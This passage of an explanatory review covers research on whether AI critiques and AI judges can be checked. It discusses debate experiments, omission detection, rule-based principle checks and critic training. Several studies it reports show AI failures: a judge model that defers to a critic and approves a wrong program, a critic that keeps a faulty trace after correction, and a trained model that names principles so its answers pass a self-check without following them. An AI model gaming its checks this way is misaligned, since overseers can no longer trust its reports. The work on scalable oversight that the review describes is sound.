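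In one gpt-oss case, the judge dismissed a valid criticism. The critic pointed out that a program fails when the input is 0. The program prints 4 and the right answer is 1, although the critic wrongly said that it prints 0. The judge responded that the program had a special rule for that input, which it doesn't, and approved the solution with 99% confidence. Running the program once would have shown the error, and OpenAI's code reviewer, for example, can do that. Running the program would also have exposed a false objection in another case, where the critic traced a correct program by hand and left out a line that lowers a counter. The critic repeated the same faulty trace after the proposer had pointed out the omission.

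Every critic model was better at judging solutions than at producing them. The critics solved 60–74% of the problems and judged 76–91% of the solutions correctly. The gap didn't predict where debate would help. It is also less impressive than it looks, because a critic that approved every solution would be right about as often as the proposer was, so any critic that did better than that would show a gap.

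A more direct test compares the judge's score with and without the critic's first statement. For the Qwen3.5-35B judge, that statement raised the score from 66 to 85. Part of the rise came from instructions that had made the unaided judge too suspicious, and with simpler instructions the score rose from 75 to 85. A larger judge, Qwen3.5-122B, started at 80 and also reached 85. The weaker judge therefore matched the stronger one once it had the critic's statement, as we would expect if checking a criticism takes less skill than finding the fault. Later rounds of argument added almost nothing.

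The weaker judge may have done this partly by following the critic. When it could see the critic's statement, it rejected correct solutions in 3.4% of all cases, and the critic had objected to correct solutions in 3.5%. The totals don't show whether these were the same cases, but they suggest that the judge removed few of the invented objections. Removing such objections is the main job of a program that checks self-critiques. The study therefore gives more support for using a strong critic to help a weak judge than for using the judge to filter the critic's objections.

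### Faults that no objection mentions

An omission is harder to spot than a false statement because nothing in the text shows where something is missing. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured the difference with model-written explanations of moral judgements about pictures and short descriptions. They altered sound explanations by removing a needed premise, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. People reported an error in 39.4% of the explanations that lacked a premise, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 15.5% of the sound ones.

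How well a model found the missing premises depended heavily on its instructions. The last column of the next table assumes that 20 of every 100 explanations lack a premise and the rest are sound.

| Instruction to the model | Missing premises detected | Sound explanations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for errors in general | 31% | 20% | 28% |
| Look for each type on a list of errors | 79% | 20% | 50% |
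| Look for omissions in particular | 90% | 50% | 31% |

Giving the critic a list of error types is worthwhile because it more than doubles detection without adding false alarms. Pushing the critic harder to find omissions mostly produces complaints about missing statements that weren't needed. Some of the undetected omissions may have been harmless, because readers fill in an obvious premise without noticing.

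Repeating a check helps little. When Park and colleagues ran the same check five times on each explanation, every run detected every contradiction, but 58% of the omissions went undetected in all five runs. Omissions were also the most common error in the models' unedited explanations, according to GPT-5.2.

These figures describe the search for omissions. Checking a reported omission is much easier. If a critic writes that the drug-trial reply never mentions a control group, the checker only has to look for a mention of one. But even a perfect checker can't test an objection that the critic never raises.

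In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) calls this the difference between correctness and completeness. If someone solves x² = 9 and answers x = 3, substituting 3 confirms that the answer is correct but can't reveal that −3 is missing. More substitutions won't help, because each one tests only a value that somebody has proposed. A program that solves the equation algebraically can show that there are exactly two roots. Yin argues that completeness is possible only for properties that someone can specify formally in this way. Fact-checking and medical diagnosis don't qualify, so a check there can at best confirm what somebody has proposed.

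Yin's scheme is one author's conceptual framework, and Yin describes its evidence as modest. But the distinction is well established in program verification, and it applies directly to critiques. It also matters in formal proof when a system checks an argument one step at a time. If a proof handled positive and negative numbers correctly but omitted zero, each step would pass even though a formal proof of the whole theorem would fail.

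Sun and colleagues measured recall by comparing the critique with a model-written reference, but this is only a partial remedy because the reference may itself be incomplete. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that judging a presented item is recognition, while writing a complete list requires producing every item from scratch, and that models leave items out without any sign that they have done so.

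### Which errors are easier to check than to find

Checking a criticism is most clearly easier than finding the fault when the criticism contains something that software can run, calculate or look up, such as a shorter route, a failing input or a misquoted figure. If the model that produced the work is more capable, this evidence is harder to find but no harder to confirm. Running a critic's failing test doesn't establish that the test itself is right, which can be harder to determine. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites an earlier study in which models were better at writing the expected result of a software test than at recognising which expected results were right.

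Checking is less clearly easier when the criticism concerns a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and kept the ability to confirm it longer when training moved on to other material, which favours checking. But after further training on a changed version of a fact, the models gave the new answer and still confirmed both the old and the new. A checker with this flaw could agree that a figure is out of date and, asked separately, approve the same figure. Looking the figure up in a current source avoids the problem.

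When an inference in ordinary prose is faulty, an objection shows the checker where to look, but the checker must still judge the step. The advantage of having the objection then depends on whether the checker judges the step itself or defers to the critic. The gpt-oss judge tended to defer to both its proposer and its critic. If nobody has mentioned a fault, there is no advantage, because somebody still has to find it.

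Davidson and colleagues also describe an aesthetic gap, in which people recognise great prose they could never write. Recognition may well be easier than production there too, but no exact test can confirm it. According to *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a checker in such a field can only judge quality approximately, so selecting with it improves the average result but does not guarantee that any particular one is good.

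## Whether criticisms of open-ended work can be checked against principles

A critic can rarely point to a test that an essay or a piece of advice fails, but it can cite a written principle that the text violates. Critics in Constitutional AI do this, as do examiners who use a grading scheme. These criticisms are still hard to check because most principles are as open to interpretation as the text itself.

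The last objection to the drug-trial reply was of this kind. Suppose the principle reads "Do not state a conclusion more strongly than the evidence supports", and the critic quotes "the drug therefore works" as a breach. The critic is then making five claims:

1. The reply contains the quoted words.
2. The list of principles contains the quoted principle.
3. The principle applies to this reply.
4. The quoted words breach it.
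5. No other principle outweighs it here.

Fixed rules can settle claims 1 and 2, because a text search will find the two quotations or fail to find them.

Claim 3 is the first that requires interpretation. If the user asked whether the drug works, the principle clearly applies. If the user asked what the trial's authors concluded, the reply may only be reporting their conclusion, and the principle may not cover reports of other people's views. The critic in the shoplifting example got this step wrong when it applied a concern for young children to a conversation that involved no young children.

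Claim 4 depends on what "works" means to the reader. It could mean that the drug has been proved effective, which a trial without a control group can't show, or only that patients did well in this trial. Checking claim 5 requires comparing principles. If another principle calls for short answers, the generator can probably satisfy both by adding "but the trial had no comparison group". The conflict is harder to avoid if the user demanded a one-word answer. If claim 5 is false, the objection can still be valid, because the answer does breach the principle, but the generator shouldn't act on the objection.

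A checker that judges each of claims 3, 4 and 5 correctly 90% of the time gets all three right only 73% of the time, if its errors are independent.

### Writing principles as rules a program can run

One response is to rewrite principles until they leave nothing to interpret. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) argues that most requirements become objective once the context is specified. Even a subjective-sounding requirement like "good customer service" may mean, at one company, that an agent acknowledges the problem before offering solutions and never promises a date without checking availability. At a particular hospital, "good medical advice" may include recommending only drugs on its approved list.

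In Ball's system, a language model first converts an answer into a structured record of its claims, calculations, citations and other parts. The system then checks the record against fixed rules, for example by looking up every recommended drug on the approved list. If the answer breaks a rule, the system corrects it, checks the correction, and uses the corrected answer for training. The rule language is limited so that every check finishes and gives the same result on the same record.

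The system has a fixed procedure for claim 5. Rules about correctness outrank rules about safety and regulation, which outrank rules about structure and style. Within a rank, each rule has a priority number, and if the numbers are equal, the rule whose name comes first alphabetically wins. This always produces a decision, but when the names break a tie, renaming a rule could reverse it.

Rules work well for requirements that lose little when written as code. For example, a rule can require that the number sent to a calculator equal the number just computed. Ball trained a small Llama model on tasks involving arithmetic, safe code and citations. When the model criticised its own work against prose principles that matched the rules, it still broke the rules in 7.5% of cases after training. Training with the rules themselves reduced this to 2.5%, but part of the improvement came from using a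 much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write the training records. With an open model writing them, the rate was 5.6%.

### What agreement between checkers measures

Ball also reports that models agreed with one another 67% of the time on critiques based on constitutional principles and 99.7% of the time on verdicts from fixed rules. The paper doesn't describe how these figures were obtained. It refers to a study with five human annotators and no models.

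In that study, the annotators judged 500 outputs in three ways. When asked a broad question such as "Is this good medical advice?", they agreed 63.2% of the time. When asked whether the output recommended only approved drugs and flagged reasons a drug might be unsafe, they agreed 84.7% of the time. When they ran the rule on the output and reported the result, they agreed 98.9% of the time.

The last figure mostly shows that five people can run the same program and read its output. The rise from 63.2% to 84.7% is better evidence for Ball's argument, but making the question more precise also changed it. An answer can recommend only approved drugs, flag every danger, and still recommend the wrong drug for the patient.

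High agreement is therefore weak evidence that an objection is valid. If a rule flags every sentence containing "the drug works", every computer that runs it will wrongly flag "no study has shown that the drug works". Faulty records also cause shared errors, because a rule gives the same wrong verdict every time it runs on the same faulty record. Ball puts the best models' error rate in writing these records at 3.2%.

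For requirements such as "the reasoning is valid", Ball trains a model to act as critic and has a second model confirm that each reported fault exists, much as DeepSeek did for proofs. *CAPE* reports that invented faults fell from 19% to 4% with this method, which doesn't rely on fixed rules. The paper doesn't give a sample size, explain who decided which faults were invented, or report how many real faults the second model discarded. A checker could reach 4% by discarding most criticism, valid or not. Ball recommends adding human review for high-stakes judgements of this kind.

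Rewriting a principle as a rule can also change what it requires. For example, the principle against overstating evidence might become the rule "a reply that says a drug works must mention a control group". This rule would catch the original reply, but it would pass "this drug will cure you", which is worse. It would also pass "the drug works, although the trial had no control group", which still overstates the evidence. And it would flag the harmless remark that aspirin works for headaches.

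A developer can add a rule for each exception, but only after somebody has noticed it. A model trained on the rule may also learn phrasings that satisfy it without becoming more careful about evidence. Ball acknowledges this risk and suggests also training on human preferences to cover what the rules miss. Faithful translation is also a problem in formal proof, but a mathematical statement usually has an agreed meaning to check the translation against, which a principle about overstatement often lacks.

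### Linking a criticism to something the work claims

A checker has to know which passage a critic means before it can judge whether that passage breaches a principle. Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) studied this in *CLAIMCHECK*, using reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They used rejected papers because the public version of a rejected paper is the one the reviewers read. Experts went through 60 reviews of 41 papers, picked out 168 criticisms that disputed something a paper claimed, and then looked for the exact claims in dispute.

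They could identify such a claim for only 120 of the 168 criticisms. A checker that required every critic to quote the disputed statement would therefore have rejected almost three in ten of these human reviewers' criticisms, although some of those might have been poor anyway.

Ou and colleagues gave four models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1, three tasks:

- **Finding the disputed claim.** The models matched the experts' choices less well than the experts matched one another. But the experts' own agreement was low, with an average score of 28.5 out of 100 for choosing exactly the same claims.
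- **Labelling and rewriting a criticism.** The models were good at naming the type of complaint, such as a lack of novelty, which often shows in its wording. When they tried to make criticisms more specific, two human judges most often saw no difference. The best reviser, o3-mini, produced the preferred version 30% of the time and changed the meaning 17.5% of the time.
- **Writing a criticism of a given claim.** More than 80% of the models' criticisms raised a different issue from the reviewer's, and fewer than 10% raised the same one.

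In the last task, GPT-4o judged whether two criticisms raised the same issue, so the measure of success depended on a model's judgment. A criticism that didn't match could also still be correct. But when Ou and colleagues read the models' criticisms, they found that many were generic and some wrongly said that a paper didn't discuss a particular claim. All four models are now old, and current ones may do better.

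The finding that experts disagree is less likely to be out of date. In a pilot, five experts rated how well founded each criticism was. Ou and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was either 0.13 or 0.18 (the paper gives both figures). With agreement that low, an answer key based on one expert's rating could not be very reliable, so a model that disagreed with the key might not be wrong.

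### Models that criticise their answers against a list of principles

Two papers from a group led from Duke University test having a model critique and revise its answers against principles that the developer can change at any time. In the first, *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model answered a request while following a list of principles, then rated its answer from 1 to 5 on each. If any rating fell below 3, the model wrote a critique and revised the answer.

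One of their examples shows how much depends on claims 3 and 5. A user asks where to buy a gun for protection, and the model lists types of shops and advises checking local law. It then scores its answer 2 out of 5 on a principle about considering all perspectives on issues where cultures differ. It criticizes the answer for not acknowledging different attitudes to guns, and adds a passage about them in its revision.

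It is debatable whether that principle applies to a question about where to buy something. Another principle on the list is that answers should be concise, yet the revision lengthens the answer from 68 words to 115. The critique doesn't mention the added length, and the procedure has no separate step to check whether the objection was right.

The method reduced violations, according to GPT-4.1, which scored the answers. GPT-4.1 Mini's violation rate fell from 10.4% to 2.0% with one list of principles, and Claude Haiku 3.5's fell from 47.3% to 13.3% with another. In a test with 50 people, GPT-4.1's judgments about whether an answer violated a principle matched theirs 81% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than the people agreed with one another. This agreement would be less impressive if violations were rare in the test, because a judge that never reported one would also agree with people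 most of the time.

Bell and colleagues also trained a model on the revised answers and found that using it in the same procedure could make the results worse. They suspect the model had learned to mention the principles by name, so its answers passed the self-check even when they didn't follow them.

The follow-up, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains models to write a draft, a critique and a revision in one go. Part of the reward depends on whether a judge model rates the revision above the draft. The researchers tested five trained models on principles not used in training. Claude Opus 4.8 chose their answers over those of the untrained models in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, and over answers from the earlier procedure in 66.8% to 86.9%.

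Human judges broadly confirmed this. In a smaller sample, a majority of annotators preferred the trained model's answer in 85.3% of comparisons, and Claude preferred it in 91.3%. The researchers left out legal questions because they had trouble validating the judge on them.

Neither people nor Claude judged whether the critiques were valid. The trained models revised more than 90% of their drafts, which may have been reasonable because many of the test prompts were designed to provoke violations. But rewarding a model for successful revisions encourages it to find fault with every draft, and a revision can be better than the draft even when the critique invents a fault. The method also has no explicit way to rank principles, so the model decides claim 5 itself.

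### Rewarding critiques that improve a piece of writing

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) connects the critique more closely to the revision for creative writing and research reports. A judge model receives the request, the first draft, the critique and the revised draft. It gives a score from 1 to 10 based on whether the critique identified a real weakness, the generator followed the critique, that aspect of the writing improved, and the result still fits the request. This score is the critic's reward.

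This should discourage critiques that sound sensible but don't help the generator, and critiques that get credit for an improvement they didn't cause. Kim and colleagues tested whether the content of a critique mattered by having the same generator revise the same drafts with different feedback. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100 on a writing benchmark.

| Feedback given to the generator | Average gain |
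|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 0.97 |
| Generic advice | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| A critique of this draft, from an untrained larger model | 1.49 |
| A critique of this draft, from the trained critic | 2.78 |

Swapping critiques between drafts is a useful way to test whether any critic is responding to the text it was given. If a critique of some other text helps just as much, the critic fails. The trained critic clearly passed, since its critiques lost most of their benefit when attached to the wrong drafts.

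Passing this test still doesn't prove that the objections are valid, because a writer wrongly told that a good opening is dull might write an even better one. Models also supplied nearly every measure of success. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B gave the rewards, and a separate evaluator model scored the writing. Claude Opus 4.8 re-scored some of the training examples and chose the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts, which makes it unlikely that the rewards reflect one model's quirks. But the two models could still share preferences that people don't have.

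The human evidence covers only 50 prompts. Three students preferred writing from a generator trained with the new critic to writing from the original generator by 42 to 3, with 5 ties. They did not judge the critiques.

### Judging research proposals without a written standard

For some work, experts have preferences but no complete list of principles behind them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. People often disagree about such choices, so the benchmark uses cases where they agreed, according to Anthropic's summary. On 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

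Guessing would score 50% on average. With only 92 pairs, a random guesser would match at least 55 (60%) about 4% of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. Even the best model was therefore hard to distinguish from guessing. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the benchmark on newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two scored near chance and that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, scored below it. Progress in mathematics and programming apparently hasn't carried over to this kind of judgement.

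The human preferences are also an imperfect standard. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* estimated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had written out little reasoning and had no web search. More effort might have changed both the people's and the model's verdicts. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, not whether the preferred project would have produced better results.

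These results give little reason to trust a model to check an objection such as "this experiment wouldn't tell us anything important." Checking one objection is probably easier than choosing between two proposals, but an objection like this requires much the same judgement.

### When qualified examiners disagree

The Thai bar examination, which qualifies people to practise law in Thailand, has an official grading scheme. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 language models grade the same 15 essay answers. Each grader used the question, the grading scheme, a reference answer and the candidate's answer.

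The scheme gives 0 or 1 out of 10 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning. It doesn't specify how to mark an answer that reaches the correct conclusion without citing the section of law that decides the case. Three of the answers did this. The table shows the marks from the three examiners (A, B and C) and from three of the models.

| Answer | A | B | C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
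|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The graders noticed the same omission but disagreed about how serious it was. General strictness explains little of the difference, since A's average on the other 12 answers was 5.5, compared with 6.3 for B and 6.1 for C.

None of the 26 models consistently took A's view. On these three answers, 22 gave marks in or near the range that B and C used, three fell between the two views, and one small model came close to A's. Across all 15 answers, the three models in the table had an alpha of 0.77, and the examiners had 0.36. This difference came entirely from the question on which the examiners had split. On the ten answers to the other two questions, where the scheme was clear, both groups had an alpha of 0.75, so the overall figures do not show that the models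 were more reliable graders.

Suppose a critic objected that one of these answers should fail because it didn't cite the decisive section. Most of the models would probably reject the objection, although a qualified examiner would uphold it. If people saw only the disputes that divided the models, as in Marro and colleagues' contest, they might never see this one. The most accurate verdict on the objection would be that the scheme doesn't settle it.

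Three answers and one dissenting examiner are a small basis for general conclusions, and A's reading may be poor. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings legitimate, and warn that choosing a model for its agreement with a group of experts favours whichever reading most of the group holds.

The Bar Council could end this dispute by adding a one-sentence rule to the scheme. Examiners and models could then apply it to the next answer with the same omission. Neither agreement among the models nor a majority of examiners can replace that rule, because only the Bar Council has the authority to write it.

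### Which decisions to leave to people

The strongest argument for human judgement is that a model lacks the authority to decide what the principles leave open. When a principle clearly covers a case, a model can predict how the people responsible for that principle would rule. But when no principle clearly covers the case, or two principles conflict, those people may not have decided yet, so the model has no ruling to predict. By giving a verdict anyway, the model would be making policy on their behalf, even if a panel of other models agreed with it. This argument would hold even if models became better than people at applying principles.

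People are inconsistent too, so they shouldn't necessarily check every objection. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS in 2014 in which two committees independently reviewed the same 166 papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Replacing a model with one person could therefore mean replacing a consistent bias with judgments that depend more on chance.

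People also can't keep up with the volume. Constitutional AI alone produced about 732,000 critiques. At two minutes each, checking them would take one person 24,400 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. At ten minutes each, it would take 61 years.

A more realistic plan is to have people judge a small share of the cases and extend their judgement to the rest. For this purpose, a written reason is more useful than a verdict. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both of the model's replies ask what this means, and an annotator prefers the longer one because the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. A checker that learned only from the choice could wrongly conclude that the annotator values detail.

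*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses written reasons to train a model that compares two answers and explains its choice. Rewarding only the choice would leave open the loophole that DeepSeek found in its first critic. The loophole would also be wider here, because a guess between two answers is right half the time.

Of their 60,000 training examples, 12,000 came with a critique written by a person. A language model turned these critiques into lists of the points that a good critique should make, and another model learned to write such lists for examples that had no human critique. A verifier model then compared each new critique with its list and counted the points it made correctly (m), left out (u) or got wrong (e). The score is:

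2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Suppose the list for the drug-trial reply has three points: the arithmetic is wrong, the trial had no control group, and the conclusion is too strong. A critique that correctly identifies the arithmetic error, wrongly states that the control group was too small, and never mentions the conclusion scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2), or 0.4.

Adding this score to the reward made the explanations more reliable. Li and colleagues measured how often a correct choice came with an explanation that largely disagreed with the human critic's main argument. This share fell from 25.8% without the score to 17.1% with it. Results also improved steadily as the number of human critiques rose from none to 12,000. However, GPT-5.5 graded the explanations, so these figures again depend on a model's judgment.

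The formula has a serious gap for checking self-critiques because it counts errors only on listed points. A critique that makes all three points about the drug trial correctly and then adds five invented faults still scores 1. To close the gap, people would also have to mark which objections in a sample of critiques are false, as mathematicians did for DeepSeek. In open-ended work, they would disagree about some objections, so the labels would need a third option for cases that the principles don't settle.
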